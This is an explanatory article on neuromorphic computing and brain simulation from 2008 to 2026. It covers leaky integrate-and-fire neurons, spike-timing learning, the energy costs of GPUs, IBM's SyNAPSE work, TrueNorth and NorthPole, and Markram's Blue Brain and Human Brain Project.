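# Neuromorphic Hardware and Brain-Inspired Routes to Advanced AI, 2008–2026

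## How brains, neuromorphic chips and ordinary AI chips compute

Neuromorphic computing is the design of computer hardware and algorithms modelled on the nervous system. The field began in the late 1980s, when Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at Caltech, started building silicon circuits that behaved like nerve cells. It grew much larger after 2008, when the American defence research agency DARPA started SyNAPSE, a programme to build a computer similar in form and function to a mammalian brain. IBM developed its TrueNorth chip under that programme. The University of Manchester built SpiNNaker, Heidelberg University built BrainScaleS, Intel built the Loihi chips, and Chinese groups built several families of their own, while other teams simulated brain tissue on supercomputers. The builders promised, with differing emphasis, brain-scale machines that would use little power and learn as they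 ran. Over the same years, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on ordinary graphics chips, produced the AI systems now in general use.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from other neurons and sometimes sends one of its own. At rest, the voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential, is about −70 millivolts. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a pulse about a millisecond long that travels along its output fibre. A neuron's spikes are nearly identical, so their timing and frequency carry the information. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and each synapse has a strength that sets how far an arriving spike moves the receiving cell's potential. Neuroscientists think that learning and long-term memory depend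 largely on changes in these strengths.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, a figure from a 2009 count of four male brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later count of five elderly women's brains, made with the same technique, gives 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the later count, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Comparisons with chips need only the order of magnitude. For synapses, the review *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average of about 7,000 for each neuron in the cortex and a total of 1.5 × 10¹⁴, near the bottom of the commonly used range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

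The brain does all this on roughly 20 watts. It makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), and a resting adult uses around 100 watts in total. Most of the brain's energy goes to things other than calculation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), cites an estimate that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 1.67 watts for communication and 0.05 watts for computation. Sending signals is also the largest use of energy in silicon chips.

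### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Almost every machine in this field needs a simplified neuron, and the commonest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which descends from work that Louis Lapicque published in 1907. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* builds it from two ingredients: an equation for the membrane potential and a threshold for firing. The model treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, beside a resistor, through which the charge leaks away. In the form that Musacchio (2023), in *Integrate and Fire Model*, derives from that circuit, the equation is

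τ · dU/dt = −(U − E) + R · I

Here U is the membrane potential, E its resting value, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, and it sets how quickly the effect of past input fades. The term −(U − E) is the leak, which pulls the potential back toward rest more strongly the further it has moved. When U reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets U.

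To run the equation on a computer, a programmer divides time into steps and adds the change in voltage at each step. In this example, the resting potential is −70 mV, the threshold is −50 mV, the time constant is 10 ms and the step is 2 ms, so each step applies 2/10, or 0.2, of the right-hand side. A steady current of 0.5 nanoamperes through a resistance of 100 megaohms makes R · I equal to 50 mV.

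| Time | Calculation | New potential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | −70 + 0.2 × (0 + 50) | −60 mV |
| 4 ms | −60 + 0.2 × (−10 + 50) | −52 mV |
| 6 ms | −52 + 0.2 × (−18 + 50) | −45.6 mV: a spike, then reset to −70 mV |

The gains shrink from 10 to 8 to 6.4 mV because the leak grows as the potential rises. If the current stops during the middle step, the potential falls from −60 to −62 mV, the last step raises it only to −53.6 mV, and the neuron does not spike. If R · I is below 20 mV, the potential levels off under the threshold and the neuron never spikes, however long the current flows. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of its input as well as the quantity. Unlike a unit in a standard feed-forward network, it also carries a small memory, its potential, from one moment to the next.

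The model needs little computation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations for each simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, which tracks the ion channels that produce a real spike, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The simpler model leaves out branching input fibres, ion channels and bursts of rapid firing. Nobody has established whether any of these matters for intelligence, or even for reproducing a particular brain.

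### Learning from spike times

A network of such neurons does nothing useful until something sets its synapses. The standard brain-inspired rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, usually shortened to STDP. If a spike from the sending neuron arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, the synapse gets stronger. If it arrives shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. The window is some tens of milliseconds wide. A common form of the rule, with s for the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, is

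- s positive: change in strength = A · e^(−s/T)
- s negative: change in strength = −B · e^(−|s|/T)

With A = 0.010, B = 0.012 and T = 20 ms, a synapse strengthens by 0.0061 if the sender fires 10 ms before the receiver and weakens by 0.0073 if it fires 10 ms after. The rule thus strengthens inputs that could have helped cause the spike. It refines an older principle, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, that neurons active together strengthen their connection. On its own, Hebb's principle makes strong synapses stronger without limit, so modellers have to add a constraint. The weakening half of STDP provides part of that constraint when B exceeds A.

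STDP appeals to chip designers because it is a local learning rule. A synapse needs only two spike times, both available at its own ends, so millions of synapses can adjust at once with no central controller. The simple rule is incomplete as a model of biological synapses, since Zanichelli and colleagues note that it misses effects that depend on firing frequency and on bursts. The bigger gap for engineering is that the rule doesn't use any information about whether the network's answer was right. A synapse can pick up regularities in its input, but one deep in the network receives no signal that it contributed to a mistake at the output.

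Deep learning gets such a signal from backpropagation, its standard training method. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the desired output and passes the error backwards through every layer to calculate how much each weight (the artificial counterpart of a synapse's strength) contributed to it. Training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation requires extra data movement and memory, because every layer must keep its intermediate results until the error comes back.

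### How a GPU runs a deep network

A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation in parallel. This suits deep networks because nearly all their work is one operation, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. To compute each output, a layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs a million MACs for each list of inputs it processes. In the ordinary dense form, the GPU performs all of them even when some inputs are zero.

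The weights of a large network do not fit beside the arithmetic units, so the processor loads them from separate memory chips as it needs them. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, and the later Blackwell Ultra has 288. A network of a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so storing it requires 25 H100s or seven Blackwell Ultras.

Moving those weights takes far more energy than using them. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gave figures in Communications of the ACM in 2022. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Carrying them one millimetre across the chip takes 1,900 femtojoules, and fetching them from main memory takes 1.3 million, about 64,000 times as much as adding them. Nearly all of the energy for a memory fetch goes into driving signals along wires rather than reading the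 memory cells, so it rises with distance. Reading 64 bits from a small memory block on the chip takes 640 femtojoules, while reading them from a large on-chip memory built from the same blocks takes 58,000.

The full 64,000-fold gap appears only in specialised chips that have removed the overhead of handling instructions. On an ordinary central processor, that overhead raises the energy of the addition to 80,000 femtojoules, and the gap shrinks to about fifteenfold. Deep learning also uses narrower numbers. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5,000 for each bit read from main memory. Fetching one 16-bit weight therefore takes 80,000 femtojoules, roughly 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it.

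GPUs avoid much of this penalty by batching, which means fetching a weight once and applying it to many inputs. With 64 inputs in a batch, each input's share of the fetch energy is 1,250 femtojoules. With 500, the share is about equal to the energy used by the arithmetic. These figures exclude traffic within the chip, which batching does not remove. A company answering millions of requests can fill large batches, but a drone reacting to its own camera has one input at a time and cannot wait for more. Dally observes that a network run with a batch of one uses each word once, so an ordinary cache, a small store for recently used data, has nothing to reuse. The case for brain-like chips has therefore always been stronger for small devices handling a live signal than for data centres, even though several of the large projects promised brain-scale machines.

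### What neuromorphic designers borrow

Attempts to build neurons in hardware predate Mead's work. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds made a learning machine from vacuum tubes and motor-driven dials. Mead noticed that silicon already does some of what nerve cells do. A transistor held below its normal switching voltage still passes a tiny current that depends exponentially on the voltage, much as the current through a nerve cell's ion channels does. Mead and Misha Mahowald used this effect to build a silicon retina, and Mead's 1989 book *Analog VLSI and Neural Systems* taught the method to many engineers.

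Later designers have taken four ideas from the brain, in different mixtures: spikes, memory beside computation, analogue physics and on-chip learning.

Spikes allow event-driven computation, in which a circuit works only when a signal arrives. In an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester described putting processors to sleep whenever no spikes come in. Because a spike is either there or not, a synapse that receives one can add its weight to the neuron's potential without multiplication. Engineers call each such arrival a synaptic event and count these events as they count MACs on a GPU. A network whose neurons fire constantly gains little from event-driven computation, and delivering each spike to the right addresses adds overhead.

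Placing memory beside the computing circuits reduces the time and energy spent fetching data. The common design spreads small blocks of memory across the chip, each next to the circuits that use it. A more radical design computes inside the memory. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a device at a crossing in a grid of wires. A voltage applied to a row drives a current through each device equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid performs a whole matrix multiplication without moving the weights. Katti and colleagues judge in-memory designs to be further from market than the common design because the devices vary and drift. The common design's drawback is that on-chip memory takes up a lot of area per bit, so each chip holds few weights and a large network needs many chips.

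In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) leave IBM's NorthPole out of their timeline of systems because neurons are not the chip's basic computing units, though they count its design as brain-inspired. They concede that conventional top-down engineering could reach the same optimisations, but argue that copying evolution's solutions will get there sooner.

An analogue circuit can behave like the neuron equation instead of calculating it. The integrate-and-fire equation describes a capacitor and a resistor, so a designer can build that pair in silicon, feed it current and read the voltage, without the arithmetic in the table above. Katti and colleagues compare a filter made from two analogue elements with a digital equivalent that takes dozens of logic blocks. Analogue circuits are less precise, because no two manufactured transistors are identical and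 their behaviour shifts with temperature. Most analogue designs still send spikes between neurons digitally, because a pulse that is either present or absent survives noise.

On-chip learning lets the weights change while the chip runs, usually through a local rule such as STDP. Loihi and SpiNNaker support it, but most neuromorphic processors do not and run weights trained beforehand on a GPU. This keeps the chip simple and lets users train with mature deep-learning software, though it means the chip cannot adapt as it runs.

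### Three senses of "brain-like"

Press releases and research papers apply the phrase "brain-like" to three separate things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence about another.

Brain-like hardware is a chip that uses some of the four borrowed ideas, though the network it runs may come from ordinary deep learning. Brain-like learning algorithms change a network by rules modelled on biology, such as STDP, and can run on any computer, including a GPU. Emulation is the attempt to reproduce an actual brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve that word for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail, and they call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary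 never mentions, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern GPU is fast enough but has too little memory. The lack of data is a harder problem, because hardly any experiments have recorded both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain.

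Distinguishing these senses matters most for the larger claims. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope machines whose architecture mirrors the human brain's will be easier to align with human values, meaning easier to direct toward the aims people intend. That hope depends on brain emulation or something close to it. A chip that stores its weights beside its arithmetic circuits and runs a network trained by backpropagation doesn't support it, and neither does a large neuron count. The 5.2 billion neurons announced for SpiNNaker2, the largest system on Kudithipudi and colleagues' timeline, would be about 6% of the usual figure for a human brain, but they are simplified units whose connections need not resemble any brain's.

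## IBM's brain-inspired chips: TrueNorth and NorthPole

### The SyNAPSE programme

In 2008, DARPA called for proposals for its SyNAPSE program, short for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. "Plastic" is neuroscientists' term for synapses that change strength. Dharmendra Modha, the computer scientist who led IBM's team, copied passages of the call into a blog post, *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* (Modha, 2008). In them, DARPA estimated that programmable computers were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex, real-world settings. It attributed this partly to the fact that people have to devise an algorithm for every task, whereas a brain learns the useful features of its surroundings by itself. DARPA wanted electronics that could learn this way and that engineers could scale up to the size of a brain. It refused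 to fund research that would bring only gradual improvements.

IBM, Hewlett-Packard and HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, competed under DARPA's SyNAPSE programme. HRL's first contract was worth up to $16.2 million and IBM's up to $4.9 million, according to DARPA's award notice *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008) and its matching notice for IBM. By August 2013 IBM had won about $53 million, including $12 million for the last phase, as it reported in *IBM creates new foundation to program SyNAPSE chips inspired by human brain* (2013).

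DARPA funded the work in phases. IBM first had nine months to make nanometre-scale devices that behaved like synapses. HRL planned to spend the following 15 months combining such devices with electronic neurons into small circuits that learned from their surroundings, according to Nanowerk (2008). In R&D World's *Learn, adapt, respond* (2011), DARPA's programme manager, Todd Hylton, said the contractors had demonstrated all the building blocks. They were next to make whole chips and test them on navigation and perception in virtual environments, and then to build systems of many chips.

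The final target was a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. IBM added that it should draw one kilowatt, 50 times what the brain uses, and take up less than two litres, about the volume of a brain. The neuron count is well short of the human brain's 86 billion, but the synapse count is within the usual range for a human. The target implied 10,000 synapses per neuron, a ratio that caused IBM trouble later.

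### The "cat-scale" simulation

IBM's first large results came from simulations on supercomputers. Modha's group had been simulating networks of simplified neurons since 2006, beginning with 8 million, which it counted as 40% of mouse scale. In November 2009 it announced a network on the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* (Modha, 2009) gives its size as 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It ran on a Blue Gene/P machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Modha said in one place that the simulation ran 83 times slower than real time, and in others that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower.

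Each simulated neuron was a single point with no branches. The team wired the neurons together using statistics from cat cortex, since nobody had mapped an individual cat's brain, and let the synapses change strength. When the team gave the network a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo, activity spread through the layers in patterns that resembled recordings from living brains. Modha cautioned that the network was not learning the logo. He also forecast that near-real-time simulation at human scale might be possible in 2019, on a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second. The first machine officially ranked at that speed arrived in 2022.

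The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Within days Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who ran Blue Brain, a competing simulation with far more detailed neurons, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and copied it to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quoted the words "scam", "hoax" and "PR stunt". The full text, which a GitHub user reposted (jbenet, 2012), also includes technical objections. Markram wrote that the neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels, that simulating a billion of them took only a big enough computer, and that several existing programs could have done it. He also wrote that the result did not come close to the complexity of even an ant's brain.

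Markram described the neurons accurately, but so had Modha. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that Modha kept correcting journalists who wrote "cat brain" instead of "cat-scale simulation". The charge that the computing was trivial looks weaker. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, which was working for IBM's rivals in SyNAPSE, told the magazine that he did not think other simulators could handle a machine of that size. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between processor cores.

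Neither project's model behaved like an animal. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the activity in both resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy more than anything a cat does, because neither model had senses or muscles. In a book extract, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung applied Markram's criticism to Markram's own project, Blue Brain. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like, he wrote, and Blue Brain had no clear criterion for judging success either. The same criticism applies to every claim of scale in this field. "Cat-scale" described how many parts a model had, without indicating what they could do together.

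### The 2012 run

Three years later IBM announced a much larger simulation, this time of its own planned chip design. A program called Compass reproduced the design in software so that engineers could study it before manufacture. The team ran Compass on Sequoia, a Livermore supercomputer with nearly 1.6 million processor cores. In *10¹⁴*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported simulating 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, 1,542 times slower than real time. Each experiment covered 500 one-millisecond steps, so half a second of simulated activity took about 13 minutes.

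The title refers to DARPA's goal of 10¹⁴ synapses, which IBM's simulation passed. The simulation had 53 times as many neurons as DARPA wanted and about six times as many as a human brain. Each neuron in IBM's design had only 256 synapses, so the team could reach the synapse target only by adding neurons.

Modha (2012), in a blog post also titled *10¹⁴*, wrote that the network had 77 regions, with long-distance connections modelled on those of a monkey's brain. Both the report and the post include the disclaimer that IBM had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. Modha later used the run to argue for new hardware. He estimated that a conventional computer would need 12 gigawatts to run the simulation in real time, roughly the output of a dozen nuclear reactors.

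### How TrueNorth works

IBM unveiled TrueNorth, the chip that Compass had been simulating, in *Science* in August 2014. *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (Modha, 2014) reports that the chip has 5.4 billion transistors and draws about 70 milliwatts, less than a thousandth of the power of a desktop processor. IBM had promised DARPA a chip with 1,024 cores, but in November 2011 the team decided to make one with 4,096.

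Every core has the same design, with 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a grid of memory cells where the lines and neurons cross. Each cell holds one bit, which sets whether its input line connects to its neuron. A core therefore has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible synapses. The 4,096 cores together have 1,048,576 neurons and 268 million synapses, which IBM rounds to one million and 256 million.

The chip advances in steps of one millisecond, which IBM calls ticks. During a tick, a spike passes through a core like this:

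1. The spike arrives on one of the core's input lines, and the core reads that line's row of 256 bits.
2. Every neuron whose bit is on adds a weight to its membrane potential. The weight does not come from the bit. Each input line belongs to one of four types, and each neuron stores one weight, positive or negative, for each type.
3. Each neuron applies its leak, and fires and resets if its potential has reached the threshold.
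4. The new spike leaves as a small packet of data carrying the address of a single input line, on the same core or another one. A network on the chip delivers it.

Each core stores its synapses in its own memory and does almost no work when it receives no spikes. Modha describes the chip as having no clock, meaning that it lacks the fast central signal that drives every circuit in an ordinary processor. A slower signal, sent a thousand times a second, still keeps the cores synchronized.

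The design is also restrictive. A neuron can receive signals from at most 256 input lines, all in its own core, whereas a neuron in the human cortex has about 7,000 synapses. It can also send its spikes to only one input line, so sending a signal to two cores requires another neuron to copy it. Since a synapse has no strength of its own, a network that relies on finely graded weights must be changed to run on the chip.

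IBM measured TrueNorth's efficiency at 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or about 22 picojoules per operation. That is roughly a quarter of the energy an ordinary processor uses to fetch one 16-bit weight from main memory when it cannot batch. At 70 milliwatts, the chip performs about 3 billion synaptic operations per second, so its low power comes partly from an efficient design and partly from doing a modest amount of work.

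Given the same network and input, TrueNorth and its software simulator, Compass, produced exactly the same spikes. The team could therefore write applications long before the chips came back from Samsung's factory, and could check the chip's logic against the software. Before manufacture, Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who found a bug in the design. Nobody did, and after testing the finished chip for a year, the team concluded that it had no fatal bugs.

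TrueNorth had no on-chip learning, so users had to work out the connections on another computer and load them. The omission is surprising because the programme had "adaptive" and "plastic" in its name and IBM had already shown that on-chip learning was possible. Modha's milestones for 2011 include a test core with 256 neurons that changed its synapses by spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In 2014 he described learning as something the team envisioned adding to a later generation.

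### How much energy did it save?

In IBM's demonstration, TrueNorth detected and identified people, cyclists and other objects in video of a street scene. Scientific American reported in 2014 that the chip used 176,000 times less energy than a general-purpose microprocessor and processed each frame 100 times faster.

But the microprocessor was running a simulator of the same kind of spiking network, not the best available program for finding cyclists, and such processors are badly suited to simulating millions of small event-driven circuits. The 176,000 is a fair measure of how much better the chip was at running that kind of network. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) put the energy saving on pattern-recognition tasks at about a hundredfold against the best traditional systems. That is more than a thousand times smaller than the headline figure and much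 closer to what a buyer would want to know. DARPA had in mind battery-powered drones and field robots, for which a hundredfold saving would still matter a great deal.

### Deep learning on TrueNorth

IBM first relied on programmers to decide which of TrueNorth's 268 million on-off connections to turn on. They built small networks called corelets, each performing one function, and combined them into larger ones. By August 2013, IBM had a library of more than 150 corelets and a teaching curriculum. Modha compared the new programming tools to FORTRAN, which made early computers practical to program.

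In *Convolutional networks for fast, energy-efficient neuromorphic computing* (2016), Steven Esser and colleagues at IBM used backpropagation to train convolutional networks for TrueNorth. These networks slide small filters across an image, detecting edges in their first layers and more complicated shapes in later ones. Two features of the chip made training difficult. Backpropagation relies on calculating how a small change in a neuron's input would alter its output, but this gives no useful result for TrueNorth's neurons, because a small change usually has no effect on whether a neuron spikes and occasionally switches the spike on or off. Backpropagation also makes thousands of tiny adjustments to a network's connections, while TrueNorth's connections allow only a few distinct values.

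The IBM team got around the first problem by treating a neuron near its threshold as if it responded gradually, but only during training. For the second, the training software kept a high-precision copy of every weight and adjusted that copy. Each time it ran the network, it rounded the weights to −1, 0 or 1, so the network learned to work with the values it would have on the chip. The team did all the training on conventional computers, then loaded the trained network onto the chip.

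Esser and colleagues tested the method on eight image and sound datasets. TrueNorth processed 1,200 to 2,600 frames per second on 25 to 275 milliwatts, with an efficiency of more than 6,000 frames per second per watt. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their best network classified 89.3% correctly, compared with 91.7% for the conventional benchmark network. A network small enough to fit on a single chip scored 83.4%.

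Those are good results for a low-power device. The paper also showed that TrueNorth worked best when it ran networks that deep learning had produced elsewhere, although DARPA had asked for an alternative to computers that depend on algorithms devised elsewhere. The tests were small, and none of the eight datasets was ImageNet, the collection of more than a million photographs that other researchers were then using to compare their networks.

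### The gap between TrueNorth and the target

The size of IBM's shortfall depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses.

| Target | Capacity of one chip | Chips needed | Power at 70 mW a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion neurons | 1,048,576 neurons | about 9,500 | about 670 watts |
| 100 trillion synapses | 268 million synapses | about 370,000 | about 26 kilowatts |

TrueNorth beats the one-kilowatt target when scaled by neuron count but misses it by a factor of 26 when scaled by synapse count. These results differ by a factor of 39 because the target allows 10,000 synapses per neuron and TrueNorth has 256. Synapses are the better measure because they store what a network has learned and account for most of its work. Modha wrote in 2008 that the brain's computation, memory and power demands seem to grow with the number of synapses, and that the brain is better described as a synaptic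 network than a neural one.

Even 26 kilowatts is too low, because it counts only the chips. In 2014 Modha set out a plan for a rack of 4,096 chips with a trillion synapses that would draw about four kilowatts. That is nearly one watt per chip, 14 times the 70 milliwatts that the chip itself uses, with the rest presumably going to the electronics that connect and power the chips. At that rate 370,000 chips would fill 91 racks and draw about 360 kilowatts. The volume target was even further off. Two litres divided among 370,000 chips leaves about five cubic millimetres for each. A TrueNorth chip covers roughly four square centimetres, so it would have to be about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, with no room for wiring or cooling.

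IBM's largest TrueNorth system had 64 chips, with about 67 million neurons (0.7% of the target) and 17 billion synapses (0.02% of the target). neural-loop's *TrueNorth*, an entry in a community directory of neuromorphic hardware, now lists the chip as "End Of Life".

IBM delivered the million-neuron chip, which was one of the milestones in its DARPA contract. The brain-scale machine was a long-term vision, and neither IBM nor DARPA came close to building it.

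### NorthPole drops the spikes

IBM described its next chip, NorthPole, in *Science* in October 2023. It performs the multiply-accumulate operations of ordinary deep learning, mostly on two-, four- or eight-bit integers, and has no spiking neurons. Like TrueNorth, it puts memory beside computation. Modha told the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025 that his team was driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture.

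NorthPole has 256 cores in a 16 by 16 grid, each with its own memory, arithmetic circuits and connections to the others. Together the cores hold 192 megabytes, about six times as much as TrueNorth's synapses. Another 32 megabytes holds data entering and leaving the chip. The host computer loads all of a network's weights into the cores before the network runs, and they stay there. After that, only the inputs and final outputs cross the edge of the chip, so NorthPole avoids the slow, energy-intensive memory fetches that a GPU makes.

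IBM's main test used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that engineers have long used to compare chips. The team compared NorthPole with a GPU made on a similar 12-nanometre process, the manufacturing generation of NVIDIA's V100 from 2017. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images for each joule of energy and returned each answer in a twenty-second of the time. For each transistor it processed five times as many images a second. (PNAS later described the chip as "five times faster", but the factor of five in the *Science* paper is this last one.)

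Comparing chips from the same manufacturing generation is a fair way to judge their designs, because it excludes gains from smaller transistors. Modha's own conclusion, "Architecture trumps Moore's Law", is about design. But the 25-fold figure overstates the advantage for someone buying a chip in late 2023, who could choose NVIDIA's H100, which was made on a much finer process and had been on sale for a year. ResNet-50 also suits NorthPole very well, because its roughly 25 million weights, at eight bits each, fill only about an eighth of the memory in the cores. Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

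### Language models on 288 cards

IBM spreads a model that does not fit on one NorthPole chip across many chips. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a cabinet of 18 servers holding 288 single-chip NorthPole cards. The cabinet weighs 730 kilograms and needs only air cooling.

IBM tested NorthPole with Granite-3.3-8b-instruct, its language model with 8 billion weights arranged in 40 layers. Each layer takes two cards and the output stage takes four, making 84 cards in six servers. Each card finishes its part of a layer and passes a short list of numbers to the next card. Because the weights stay on the cards and don't have to be fetched, a card can work efficiently on one user's request at a time, without the large batches that a GPU needs.

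This arrangement gives each user a new token (a word or piece of a word) every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 a second, while 28 users share one copy of the model. The full cabinet can run three copies and produce up to 30,000 tokens a second. A smaller model with 3 billion weights fits in a single server of 16 cards and generates each token in under a millisecond.

NorthPole's main constraint is memory. At four bits a weight, the 8-billion-weight model takes up four gigabytes, a twentieth of the memory of one H100, yet NorthPole needs 84 cards to run it. Much of the cards' memory goes to the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far to save the model from recomputing them. The system can serve 28 users at once if each has a text of up to 2,048 tokens, including prompt and answer, but only 14 if each needs 4,096. Many commercial models now accept hundreds of thousands of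 tokens. The IBM team estimates that OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in 28 servers. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 13 cabinets.

The cabinet's 30-kilowatt figure is extrapolated from one copy of the model, which drew 10 kilowatts while generating about 10,000 tokens a second, or roughly one joule per token. Less than half of that power goes to the 84 NorthPole cards, which draw at most about 55 watts each with such a model, or 4.6 kilowatts in total. The ordinary servers and fans around them use the rest. DeBole and colleagues do not compare the system with GPUs running the same model, so their results show that NorthPole can serve a language model quickly, but not that it does so more efficiently than its competitors.

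NorthPole can run trained networks but plays no part in training them. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to four degrades a model, so the IBM team retrained the Granite model for two weeks on eight H100 GPUs, the kind of hardware NorthPole competes with. The retrained model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests when running on NorthPole, against 56.4 for the original.

### Funding, flight tests and Modha's new company

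*The Long Arc* (Modha, 2026), a July 2026 post looking back on 22 years of brain-inspired computing at IBM, puts US defence funding for the work since 2008 at more than $225 million, from DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research office. That is over four times what IBM had won from SyNAPSE by 2013, so most of the money came after or outside that programme, which had promised a brain-scale machine. The Air Force paid for research behind NorthPole under a separate contract.

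Less than three weeks later, Modha announced in a post that he was the founder and chief executive of a start-up. The post consisted of that title and the words "Nothing to see here," and he has not disclosed what the company makes.

The military work has also extended to aircraft. In June 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, announced flight tests of an IBM AI processor in *Flight testing takes IBM's AI processor to new heights for technology readiness* (reposted by Modha, 2026). In July, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division announced progress on using AI and sensor data to guide a fighter's interception of another aircraft, and Modha also listed this under brain-inspired computing. NorthPole is the most likely processor in both cases, because TrueNorth is no longer in production. In 2014, DARPA proposed aircraft with tight power budgets as one use for TrueNorth.

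## Simulating a brain on supercomputers: Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

### Markram's promise

On 22 July 2009, four months before he called IBM's cat-scale simulation a hoax, Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer (Orbiter, 2019). "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to Film Platform's (2024) transcript of the documentary *In Silico*. He added that if he succeeded, he would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience.

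Markram had founded Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The project ran on an IBM Blue Gene, the same family of supercomputers that Dharmendra Modha's group used. By late 2007 the team had a first model of a neocortical column, a small cylinder of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. The human brain has more than eight million times as many neurons.

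To close that gap, Markram turned to the European Union, which was holding a competition to fund two research projects with up to €1 billion each over ten years. In October 2010 his entry, the Human Brain Project, submitted a proposal whose main goal was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". The consortium planned to simulate the brains of rats, mice, cats and monkeys first, and expected to need supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest then running. It hoped for simulated drug trials and "genuine intelligence for robots". The researchers also proposed to test their models by connecting them to robots and comparing the robots' memory, behaviour and intelligence with those of animals and people. Even steering around obstacles or remembering where a reward was would count as a major breakthrough.

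The Human Brain Project won, and started work in October 2013 with a more cautious aim. In its grant proposal, the consortium promised to provide computing infrastructure for a worldwide research effort and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". It would build six computing platforms in the opening phase, including one for brain simulation and one for neuromorphic computing, according to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants. The neuromorphic platform supported the SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS machines.

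The €1 billion was the planned total spending, half for the core project and half for partnering projects that national and other funders were to support. In June 2018 the Human Brain Project (2018) estimated that the EU would contribute €406 million by 2023. The official evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), gives a final total of €607 million.

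### How to build a piece of cortex

The Blue Brain team worked from the bottom up. It measured as many parts of the brain tissue as it could, modeled each one, combined the models and checked whether the result behaved like real tissue. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes this process for a block of cortex that handles sensation from the hind limb of a two-week-old rat.

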